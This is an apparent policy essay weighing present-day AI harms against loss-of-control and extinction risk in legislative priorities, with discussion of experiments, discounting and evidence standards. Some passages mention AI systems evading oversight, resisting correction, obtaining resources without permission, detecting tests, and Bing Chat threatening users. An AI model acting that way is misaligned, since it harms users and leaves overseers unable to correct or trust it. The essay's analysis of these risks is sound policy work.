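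The distinction between present and future victims is also weaker for AI than for threats a century away. Brauner and Chan reported in 2023 that Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to broadly surpass people's cognitive abilities within five to 20 years. If a disaster followed, most of its victims would be people alive today. Nobody can say which of them would suffer, but legislatures often protect people they cannot identify in advance, as they do with seat-belt laws.

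A law is easier to pass when its supporters can point to identifiable victims. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect the danger to their own lives. People become more concerned when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. This is a practical reason to begin with present-day harms, and it would hold even if the long-term danger were greater.

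### Known facts

A legislature that drafts a law on an existing harm can study real cases and define the conduct it wants to stop. When it regulates a system that does not exist yet, it has to guess at the design, the users and the companies involved. Gregory Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes such lawmakers as "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". He also thinks that lawmakers cannot gather the detailed local knowledge a good rule needs, that large companies influence the rules meant to restrain them, and that agencies are slow to update rules.

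Dickinson distrusts new technology statutes in general, so he does not conclude that present-day harms should get new laws first. He prefers to rely on the law of fraud, contract and negligence, which judges can apply to any machine. One of his examples is a Mississippi law that requires social media platforms to check users' ages. The law addresses a present-day concern, but compliance costs fall hardest on small companies, and the social network Bluesky stopped operating in the state. Dickinson's reasoning is an argument against most laws on chatbots as well as against a law on superintelligence. However, general law usually helps only after someone has been harmed and knows enough to sue.

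Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply the premise only to laws that restrict people. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that a liberal state should not restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A licence for developing AI models therefore needs much stronger justification than a grant for research on defences. They also want laws that produce evidence, such as duties to report serious failures, and point out that researchers know remarkably little about how criminals and other attackers use AI. On this view, lack of evidence is a reason to postpone a ban and to pass a reporting law soon.

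Sætra and Danaher make a related point from corporate risk management, where a company that has identified a risk can tolerate it, treat it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. A legislature could likewise recognise loss of control as a risk and decide to tolerate it for now. Sætra and Danaher give the example of a carbon-intensive chemical company that faces short-term hazards, such as spills, and long-term risks to its basic way of operating and its survival. Competent managers would plan for both, with effort in proportion to each risk.

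### Poor forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two sound ways to estimate a probability. Insurers count past car accidents, and poker players calculate from the known contents of a deck. Neither method works for an AI catastrophe, because there is no set of similar past events and no precise model. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Müller and Spielkamp add that a survey of experts can look like a measurement when it is only a collection of opinions.

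Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI and found that calculated probabilities and dates were very common. One article suggested that language agents could help reduce the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Another proposed 5% as a minimum acceptable level of risk. Bareis and colleagues argue that such figures lend authority to whoever produces them. They also found that almost none of the articles discussed the material conditions that advanced AI would need, such as chips, data centres and investment. Legislators can ask what any forecast assumes about these conditions.

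Reassuring predictions can be unreliable too. In a May 2023 comment for the Oxford Internet Institute, Mittelstadt and Wachter wrote that AI was not on a path to surpass human intelligence, a forecast that looks much less certain after three more years of rapid progress. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) note that leading scientists such as Hinton and Yann LeCun hold such different views of the danger that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. A legislator who cannot tell which side is wrong has no good reason to assume that the danger is negligible.

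Richards and colleagues think that legislators can wait because there will be warnings. They argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligent system would have reason to keep people alive until machines could run the whole economy. Building such an economy would take many visible steps. Governments could reconsider at each one, as they could when giving AI control over weapons.

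Swoboda and colleagues accept some of this. They say the 2023 call for a six-month pause can be understood as an attempt to use a checkpoint. But they doubt that checkpoints would work once a superintelligence exists, since a system that plans and persuades better than people could probably obtain resources or help without permission. The useful checkpoints therefore come earlier, and experts disagree about which ones they are. A government that plans to wait for a warning sign should at least decide in advance what the sign would be and pay somebody to look for it.

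### Scarce time and shared solutions

Richards and colleagues state the premise about time most clearly. They argue that governments pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers cannot study every danger, and people tend to worry about whatever others are worrying about. They compare extinction from AI to an asteroid strike, which is a real danger that governments spend little on because other problems are more pressing. Many bills certainly compete for time in the US Congress. Dickinson cites a count of more than 150 federal bills on AI in the two years to January 2025.

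Lawmakers have less need to choose between present-day harms and extinction risk if one law can help with both. Brauner and Chan argue that the two share two causes: developers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, and competition rewards companies for releasing systems before checking them properly. They propose public oversight of computing power and data, independent audits, human control of critical decisions and more money for safety research. Auditors, for example, have already found bias in facial recognition and might also discover a system that evades human control.

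*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present-day harms can make a later catastrophe more likely. Müller and Spielkamp sketch one way this could happen, in which rights violations weaken a democracy until it cannot organise a response to a disaster. If so, reducing present-day harms also reduces long-term risk. Neither work measures the size of this effect, so a committee cannot yet tell how much a law on biased software, for example, would protect against catastrophe.

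Some people conclude that no separate work on superintelligence is necessary, because AI becomes dangerous through human carelessness, greed or malice, which governments have other reasons to restrain. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They reply that somebody may have to study the extreme scenarios to learn which kinds of carelessness matter most, and that people might be unable to supervise a very advanced system adequately however careful they are.

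The two aims conflict for some measures. The table shows the probable effects of five measures, based on arguments by Brauner and Chan, Richards and colleagues, Swoboda and colleagues, and Narayanan and Kapoor.

| Measure | Present-day harms | Loss of human control |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Reveal bias and other faults | May reveal systems that evade oversight |
| Duty to report serious failures | Shows regulators what goes wrong | May give early warning |
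| Removing bias from training data | Reduces discrimination | Probably has little effect |
| Limits on publishing AI models | May reduce transparency and help monopolies | May keep dangerous systems in fewer hands |
| More competition among developers | Spreads power more widely | May make systems harder to control |

Audits and reporting duties do not require a legislature to choose between present and future harms, although they still use some of its time. Removing bias from data is worthwhile mainly for its effect today. The order of priorities matters most for laws on publishing models and on competition, because a law that reduces one kind of harm may increase the other. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor think that simply compromising between the two camps will not work.

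### Company interests

Müller and Spielkamp explain why an AI company might prefer to discuss extinction. Rules on privacy or discrimination cost it money now. A distant superintelligence does not, because profits continue if people keep control of it and no longer matter if they lose control. Meanwhile, the company can fund safety research and appear responsible. Sætra and Danaher report that the computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the Statement on AI Risk "openly regulatory interference" and suspected an attempt to slow or misdirect the EU's AI Act.

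Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for this. Many academics signed the Statement, and Brauner and Chan say that most signatories do not work for industry. Executives in other dangerous industries, such as tobacco, usually played down the risks of their products. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. A company that frightened legislators on purpose would also risk stricter rules.

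Some people on the other side have company interests too. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction risk a distraction, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote it, is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg said much the same while he was president of global affairs at Meta, as did Aidan Gomez of Cohere. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, opponents of California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk included self-interested companies as well as scholars who objected on principle.

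The people who defend paying attention to extinction risk have affiliations too. Risto Uuk, who helped write the reply by Swoboda and colleagues, works at the Future of Life Institute, and Brauner and Chan were defending a statement they had helped create. These connections are reasons to check the arguments carefully, but they do not show who is right. Legislators could learn more from the specific rules a company supports or opposes than from the dangers its executives talk about.

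### Experiments on crowding out

The best test of crowding out so far comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and balanced each sample by sex and political ideology.

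Participants were assigned to four groups. One group read about extinction, one about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and one about the benefits of AI, while a control group read nothing. Each reading group saw five news headlines with short introductions. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

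Reading about extinction made people more likely to think AI could cause it. The average rating rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. If this had crowded out concern about immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how they changed. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many comparisons Hoes and Gilardi made.

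| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | June experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in February (adjusted P below 0.01) | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in May (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 in May (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Five of the six changes are increases, though most are small enough to be due to chance. The one fall, of 0.42 points in May, was about 5% of the scale's range and narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in June. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4 for the change in the same rating, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely to be the true effect. In June, all groups also considered immediate harms more likely than extinction.

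The article's title is slightly stronger than its results, which Hoes and Gilardi summarise as no consistent evidence of distraction. In the University of Zurich's press release, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. Some readers have gone further; for example, the online commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the experiments as proof that the distraction claim is untrue.

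One limit of the experiments is that participants read five headlines once, whereas a public debate continues for years. A more important limit is that a person can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a committee has to divide limited time among them. The experiments therefore test whether fear of extinction makes people care less about bias, not whether an institution that cares about both will spend less time on bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the results are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

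### Indirect evidence from policy, searches and funding

Some evidence about institutions does exist, mostly from 2023, when public discussion of extinction risk increased suddenly. There are five kinds:

- Policy: President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as extreme risks. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on workers' rights, deepfakes and other current problems between June and November. But three of the four discussions of risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November concerned subjects related to existential risk.
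- Searches: Google searches for most researchers and groups concerned with present-day harms stayed level or rose. In a simple statistical model, more interest in extinction risk went with slightly fewer searches for copyright and slightly more for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.
- Followers: prominent critics of present-day AI gained followers on Twitter faster during and after the surge. Emily Bender, Arvind Narayanan and Meredith Whittaker each had a sudden jump.
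- Funding: the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on current harms.
- Environmental policy: rich countries had begun to control air pollution before they took up climate change, and their air continued to improve afterwards. This is a loose comparison, because the air might have improved faster if climate change had received less attention.

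Swoboda and colleagues use some of this evidence to argue that worries about distraction are overstated. They attribute the summit's agenda to its international audience and compare it to climate summits, which concentrate on warming and leave local air pollution to national governments. They add that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk.

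These facts rule out the most extreme version of crowding out, in which extinction takes up the whole agenda, but not a moderate version. ChatGPT increased interest in every AI topic, so funding for work on present-day harms, and searches about them, could have risen even if talk of extinction was limiting the increase. Grants can also take months to arrange, so some of those made in 2023 may reflect earlier decisions.

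Nobody has measured how legislators' time was divided among AI issues before and after May 2023. A researcher could sort committee hearings, drafting work and floor debates on AI from both periods by subject, then compare legislatures that took up extinction risk with similar ones that did not. If hours on discrimination grew more slowly in the first group, that would support the claim that extinction risk crowded out work on present-day harms. The effect might differ between a large parliament with many specialist committees and a small one where the same few members handle every technology bill.

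### Catastrophe narratives and political lock-in

Bareis and colleagues suggest that the damage may come through politics rather than public opinion. They argue that stories about catastrophe are already creating political lock-in, in which early choices make it hard for governments to change direction later. Their examples include a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament in which European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the warning about extinction. A year later, Yoshua Bengio, a prominent scientist who warns of existential risk, became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Center for AI Safety helped draft California's 2024 bill, which referred to models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

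The examples show that people worried about catastrophe have political influence. They are weaker evidence of lock-in, because none shows a government trying and failing to change direction. California's bill suggests the opposite, since the governor was able to veto it. Bareis and colleagues reviewed academic articles, collected in September 2024, and did not study legislatures, so their evidence is more useful for judging the quality of the arguments than their effect on politicians.

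Institutions could still lock in early priorities. Suppose a government creates an agency to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The agency hires biologists and security experts, buys computers and builds relationships with the largest developers. If a minister wanted it to investigate unfair welfare decisions five years later, it would need different staff and legal powers. An agency that hired only discrimination lawyers could have the same problem if it were later asked to test models for dangerous abilities. A legislature can reduce this danger by giving a new agency a broad mandate, though that would make the agency's priorities less clear.

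### AI as normal technology and the missing quadrant

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay offers lawmakers a way to set priorities without agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is. By "normal technology" they mean one that, like electricity or the internet, can transform society but takes decades to do so. New AI methods may arrive quickly, but companies must turn them into products, and people must then reorganise their work to use them. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity statistics, because owners first had to redesign their factories. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

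If AI develops in this way, Narayanan and Kapoor expect inequality, job losses in particular occupations, surveillance and concentrated power to matter far more than a sudden takeover. They call the takeover scenario "speculative", meaning that it depends on assumptions that research could confirm or refute, and they don't claim to know its probability.

Because they might be wrong, they recommend starting with policies that would help in either future. These include protecting a free press, hiring technical experts into government, protecting whistleblowers and building early warning systems. The aim is resilience, a society's ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. They also cautiously support some measures that would be good if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, such as encouraging companies to publish their models. Their support for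 those measures relies on their own view of AI, and someone who expects superintelligence soon would object.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restate the position for a time when AI is much more capable. They chart views by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects. Many AI executives take the first seriously and neglect the second, as do some of the industry's strongest critics, who concentrate on slowing AI itself. Another group sees the obstacles clearly but wants to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues place themselves in the less crowded quadrant, where people take both seriously.

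Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. An enthusiast may predict that AI will soon cure most diseases, and a sceptic may answer that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are slow, but would ask whether regulators could speed them up without making them less safe. They reason similarly about risk. Because they expect very capable models to remain widely available, they want many kinds of defence in addition to making the models themselves safe. They consider resilience the most neglected of these.

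Their view of extreme scenarios has also changed somewhat. The 2025 essay called the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent. The 2026 article takes seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, and its three writers have founded a research organisation, STABL, that will try to measure progress towards this. They still see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended work. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers AI agents produced.

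This position suits a legislature because it lets members compare particular measures instead of whole classes of threat. But resilience covers everything from newspapers to power grids, so a committee with limited time must still choose what to work on. The position also depends on the obstacles to rapid change remaining. If AI systems could do most of the work of reorganising companies and agencies, change could come faster than Kapoor and colleagues expect, and defences that take a decade to build would be ready too late.

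A committee with time for only one AI bill might reasonably choose to require reports of serious failures, which would help regulators find biased hiring software and might also give warning of a system that resists correction. But the report itself would not help a woman whom the software had already rejected, who would still need a discrimination law that covers automated decisions and lets her claim compensation. If existing law does not do that, her case is a strong reason to put a discrimination bill first.

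## Counting the cost of leaving long-horizon threats out

A legislature that deals with present-day harms first may leave a bill on loss of human control waiting for years. Supporters of that order tend to call this postponement, while critics call it a choice, because the existing rules stay in force in the meantime, some people benefit from those rules, and the legislature may lose its chance to act. Whether it is a good choice depends on how much harm the delay does, which lawmakers can partly estimate.

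### Existing rules as a choice

In most countries a company does not need a licence to train or release a powerful AI model. If the legislature does nothing about a future threat, that remains the case, and anyone harmed has to rely on general law. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers, application builders and users share responsibility for such harm, which can complicate a victim's claim.

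If lawmakers do nothing, they leave the largest disasters to general law, which handles them worst. Suppose a company worth $100 billion causes $1 trillion of damage. Even if it loses every lawsuit and sells everything it owns, it can pay for only a tenth of the damage. The rest falls on victims or taxpayers, who never agreed to take the risk. If no disaster happens, the company keeps its profits.

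Customers gain as well as companies, because they get new products sooner, and some patients may get better treatment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes a typical imbalance in which the benefits of a new technology are immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be unexpected, delayed and widely spread. The people who gain from the existing rules can therefore lobby for them at a time when those who will lose may not yet know that they will.

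Lawmakers need reasons for leaving a threat out, just as they do for legislating on it, though the existing rules may still be the best ones available. When Gaivoronskaya and colleagues concluded that lawmakers could postpone hypothetical threats, they did not estimate the harm postponement might cause. The law professor Simon Chesterman (2023) sees the real question about an emerging technology as when to regulate it, not whether to.

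### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge of Aston University in Birmingham explained in 1980 why the timing is so difficult. While a technology is new, governments could easily change its course, but they do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people have built businesses and habits around it and resist any change. Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma* quotes him as saying that change has by then become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

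Around 1900, for example, governments could easily have shaped motoring, but nobody knew that exhaust fumes would form smog in sunlight. By the time the chemist Arie Haagen-Smit worked this out in Los Angeles in the 1950s, millions of Americans depended on their cars.

Shen (2026) argues in a conference abstract that AI makes the dilemma worse because it develops quickly, is hard to inspect and spreads across many industries at once. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) notes that people also get used to new tools and soon expect better ones. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. A few models now support services in health care, finance and education, so a regulator who orders changes to one of them may disrupt all three.

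*Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of experience and finds that governments have often controlled technology, so the dilemma is not absolute. They did well when scientists already understood how the harm arose, even if the technology was new. They usually acted late. For example, they required cleaner engines only after millions of dirty cars were on the roads, but the air could recover. The article warns that acting late works only if the environment can absorb the harm without sudden or permanent damage.

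Governments also managed aviation and civilian nuclear power well, although experts could not fully calculate the risks. A fairly small number of skilled organisations ran these systems, almost everyone agreed that they needed strict control, and engineers built in several layers of protection. The hardest cases have been newly discovered kinds of harm, harms that depend on how people behave, and technologies too vague to define. The article puts AI in the last group.

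That seems right for AI as a whole, but less so for training the most powerful models. Only a few companies can afford it, and they need large data centres that inspectors can find. In this respect advanced AI resembles nuclear power, at least until a company publishes a model and anyone can copy it. Legislatures may therefore find training easier to control now than later.

Collingridge also proposed a remedy, although *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* finds that people cite him far more often than they engage with his arguments. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping several alternatives open. He admitted that this flexibility is usually expensive. For example, a hospital that keeps two AI suppliers so it can drop one must pay for both.

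### The deadline rule

Lawmakers can respond to the dilemma by calculating when drafting must begin. If a threat may arrive in T years, and a law takes L years from the first draft until its duties apply, drafting must begin by year T minus L. For a threat ten years away and a law that takes six years, the deadline is year four, when the threat is still six years away and would count as hypothetical under most tests. If the legislature waits to start drafting until the threat is present-day, the law's duties will apply six years after the threat arrives.

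A complicated law can realistically take six years to come into effect. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and it will have taken longer than that if its main rules for high-risk systems apply in late 2027. Bengio and colleagues observe that the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws typically take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect.

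Nobody knows T exactly, so a legislature has to decide how great a chance of being late it will accept. Suppose experts estimate a 20% chance that a threat arrives within five years and a 50% chance that it arrives within 12. If a law takes six years to put in place, a legislature that starts in year six has a 50% chance of being late. To keep that chance to 20%, it needed to start a year ago.

T should also be the last date on which a law would still work, which may be earlier than the date of the harm. If a company publishes a dangerous model in year seven and criminals first misuse it in year ten, a ban on publication is useful only if it applies by year seven.

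Legislatures can sometimes make L much shorter. The British Parliament passed its main coronavirus law within a week in March 2020. But members have little time to find mistakes in an emergency law, and no parliament can create an agency of experienced AI inspectors in a week.

Starting early has drawbacks too, because the technology may change before the law applies. Some rules identify powerful models by how much computing was used to train them, but developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it compute for longer when it answers. Bengio and colleagues note that this may make training thresholds less effective. However, the deadline rule applies to the start of drafting, and a legislature can easily revise or abandon a draft.

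### A worked example with two statutes

A legislature that wants a law can use the rule to decide when to begin, but not whether the law is worth its time. The following example compares two statutes in invented units of harm, and its numbers do not describe any real AI risk.

Statute A prevents 300 units of harm now. Statute B cuts the chance of a disaster in ten years from 10% to 5%. The disaster would cause 10,000 units of harm, so the expected harm prevented by Statute B is 5% of 10,000, or 500 units.

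Economists usually reduce future gains before comparing them with present ones. At a yearly discount rate of 3%, they divide a gain by 1.03 for each year of waiting, so 500 units ten years from now count as about 372 today. The table shows how the result depends on the rate.

| Yearly discount rate | Value of Statute B today | Statute that ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 500 | B |
| 2% | 410 | B |
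| 3% | 372 | B |
| 5.2% | About 300 | Tie |
| 7% | 254 | A |

Governments have used discount rates both above and below the one at which the two statutes tie. Circular A-4, the US government's guidance on such calculations, set rates of 3% and 7% in 2003. A 2023 revision introduced a rate of 2%, and the Trump administration restored the older version in 2025. A change of rate could therefore reverse the order of the two statutes without any new evidence about AI.

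There are good reasons to discount money. A government can invest $1 million today and have more in ten years, and people may be richer by then and need the money less. Discounting lives is harder to defend. At a discount rate of 3% a year, one death today counts as much as 19 deaths 100 years from now, and at 7% it counts as much as 868. In a summary of research on future generations, Riley Harris writes that most philosophers consider this way of discounting future people's interests unjustified.

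The discount rate matters less for a threat ten years away than for one a century away. At a 3% rate, Statute A also beats Statute B if the chance of disaster is below about 8% instead of 10%, if Statute B removes less than about 40% of the risk instead of half, or if the disaster is more than about 17 years away. Forecasters' estimates of the chance of an AI disaster differ by much more than two percentage points. A committee would therefore learn more by examining the estimated chance, and the claim that Statute B would halve it, than by debating the discount rate.

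### Permanent losses and unknown probabilities

The example treats the disaster as a single loss of 10,000 units, after which life returns to normal, but some losses are permanent. If people lost control of essential AI systems and never regained it, the damage would continue year after year.

Suppose the disaster costs 1,000 units a year forever. At a 3% discount rate, that is equivalent to a single loss of about 33,000 units when the disaster begins. Statute B, which halves a 10% chance of the disaster, is then worth about 1,240 units today, four times as much as Statute A. At 7%, Statute B is worth 363 units. Statute A now ranks first only at rates above about 7.8%.

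The two possible mistakes also differ in how easily they can be reversed. The legislature can repeal Statute B if the threat turns out to be imaginary, but it cannot undo the damage if it rejects the law and the disaster happens. This is a reason to favour the law, though repeal is not always easy. An agency's staff and the companies that sell compliance services will defend a useless rule, and researchers who have moved abroad may not return even after repeal.

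Deep uncertainty creates a different problem, because the calculation needs a probability and nobody can defend one. Suppose experts can say only that the original disaster, the single loss of 10,000 units, has a 1% to 20% chance of happening. At a 3% discount rate, Statute B is then worth between 37 and 744 units, so the committee cannot rank it against Statute A.

The legislature could choose the statute with the smaller maximum regret, meaning the most it could lose by having chosen wrongly. If it chooses A and the chance is really 20%, it loses 444 units compared with B. If it chooses B and the chance is really 1%, it loses 263 units compared with A. Under this rule, it would therefore choose B. But if experts lower the top of the range from 20% to 12%, the maximum regret from choosing A falls to 146 units, and the legislature would choose A. The method still depends on a guess, though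 about the worst plausible case rather than the probability.

Research may be a better use of the first year. Suppose a study could reveal whether the chance is 1% or 20%, and the two are equally likely. Without the study, Statute B is the better choice, with an average value of about 391 units. With the study, the legislature would choose A if the chance is 1% and B if it is 20%, for an average of about 522. The study is therefore worth about 131 units, as long as it doesn't delay the law past its deadline.

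### The evidence dilemma

Real studies of AI rarely give such clear answers. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, because AI improves quickly while evidence of its risks is slow to appear. Acting too early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which deliberately recommends no particular policy.

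Waiting does not guarantee better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous ability. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The precautionary principle, as EU courts apply it, also allows governments to act before a danger is proven, if they have more than conjecture to go on.

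Others want a stricter standard. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote that evidence of a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy". They recommended measuring marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond existing tools such as search engines. A chatbot that gives a criminal instructions he could find online in ten minutes adds little danger. The newsletter Transformer noted that many people calling for evidence-based policy were sceptical of catastrophic risk and opposed California's 2024 bill on it.

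Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that lawmakers who insist on it first will find it harder to get. They also think that the existing evidence is biased, for several reasons:

- Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the fault but never published a report on the decisions that led to it.
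- Researchers study what they can measure. They can easily catch a language model insulting a group of people, but not the subtler associations it makes between groups and words.
- A disaster without precedent leaves no record before it happens.
- Researchers come from a narrow group. Western debates about fairness often concentrate on race and gender, while in India caste, religion and language also matter a great deal.
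- AI companies do much of the research. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023.

Some of these biases also hide present-day harms. Casper and colleagues quote technology policy adviser Jacob Helberg, who said there had been no "massive evidence" of AI discrimination. A legislature that demands very strong proof could neglect biased hiring software as well as superintelligence.

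Casper and colleagues also describe how companies used demands for more research to delay laws on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". These examples show that industries can misuse uncertainty. However, the warnings were right in every case, so the examples do not indicate how often early warnings are wrong.

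Their proposal depends on distinguishing substantive rules from process rules. Substantive rules limit what a company may do, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules govern how the company does it, like a duty to print nutrition facts on the packet. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can justify delaying a substantive rule, but they treat it as a reason to pass process rules, which can produce that evidence.

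They list 15 goals, including a public register of advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine and partly adopted five by February 2025. Britain and Canada had each adopted only one, by setting up a government AI institute. No government they examined had empowered courts to compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors.

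Mandatory records matter because companies have a reason not to keep them. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns firms against putting dangers in writing. If an engineer emails a supervisor about a possible fault, a lawyer may later use the email against the company. A company that writes nothing down may look safer in court than one that investigated the fault. A duty to document risks takes away that advantage.

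Casper and colleagues call the cost of accidentally making some companies register a model "practically negligible". This is probably true of a short form, but not of all 15 goals together, since outside assessments and continuous monitoring need skilled staff. They reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, but those promises do not help a small company.

The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues apply their high standard only to highly committal policy. In 2024 they suggested a register of capable models, incident reports and early warning systems, and called for a blueprint that matches possible future conditions with responses. Casper and colleagues found these plans too vague and objected that five of the 17 authors had not disclosed their company ties. In 2025 several of the same researchers,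 who now listed their company interests, acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. They urged governments to require more disclosure and to protect independent testers.

Bommasani and Casper both helped to write the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarised points of agreement among AI researchers and encouraged governments to set up "evidence-generating reporting infrastructure" for leading developers. The groups still disagree about bans and licences, which require someone to decide how much evidence is enough.

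### Law for future generations

People who will live a century from now cannot vote or complain to their representatives, so a legislature can neglect them without any political consequences.

Many legal scholars think the law should better protect people in the far future. *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?* (Martínez and Winter, 2022) reports two surveys, one of more than 500 legal academics in English-speaking countries and one of more than 1,000 American adults. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much their legal system protects various groups and how much it should. For people in the far future, the desired rating was two and a half to three times the current one, and roughly equal to the protection participants thought people alive today receive.

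In the survey of academics, 74.5% agreed that the law has feasible and predictable ways to influence the world at least 100 years from now, and 40.9% agreed for 1,000 years. According to Harris, 56% thought the law could help with the long-term risks of AI, compared with 84% for climate change.

These figures show sympathy for future people more clearly than they show that participants would prioritize them. Participants could rate every group highly because the survey did not ask them to trade one group's protection against another's. About 80% of the academics were at least somewhat liberal, although Martínez and Winter found similar patterns among conservatives. Predictions about the next century are also hard to check. Harris notes that national constitutions last only about 17 years on average, though some legal ideas have lasted much longer, and Roman law still influences many countries.

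About a third of the constitutions in force mention future generations, mostly in connection with the environment or natural resources. These commitments have achieved little in practice, and Alemanno, in *Protecting Future People's Future*, calls them "unfulfilled promises". To make them effective, a legislature has to give somebody the power and the money to act for future generations.

### Speculation, tiny probabilities and false alarms

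In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objects to spending even this much effort on distant possibilities. He wrote about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but his argument applies to any future technology. He criticizes sentences that begin with an unlikely "if" and continue with an urgent "then". For example, somebody says that if scientists learn to extend life indefinitely, society must decide who has a right to the treatment. The treatment then seems inevitable, and people start debating who should get it instead of asking whether it will ever exist.

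Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource that people should not waste on incredible futures. He contrasts debates about such futures with global warming, where governments became convinced that the trend was real before looking for ways to slow it. He also complains that enthusiasts reverse the burden of proof by asking sceptics to show that something is impossible, when the enthusiasts should show that it is likely.

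He criticised Nick Bostrom, for example, for arguing that people should take seriously the possibility of human-level AI by 2050, but that possibility looks far more credible now than it did in 2007. Many of his other examples, such as immortality and factories that assemble anything from molecules, still seem remote. Sceptics have to make forecasts to decide which futures are incredible, and those forecasts can be wrong too.

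Defenders of speculation reply that a rule against it would leave scientists without guidance while it could still change their research. It would also exclude some unlikely but very severe threats. They think ethicists should work on whatever would do the most good, whether it concerns the present or the future. This answers Nordmann's claim that speculation is wasteful in principle. His advice to check the "if" before discussing the "then" is still useful, and a committee can follow it for each threat.

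The problem behind the comparison with Pascal's wager also arises when the loss is finite. Suppose a campaigner proposes Statute C, which would reduce the chance of losing a billion units in ten years by one in a million. Its expected gain is 1,000 units, or about 744 at a 3% discount rate, so it beats both Statute A and Statute B. But if the true reduction is one in a billion, which no study could distinguish from one in a million, Statute C is worth less than one unit.

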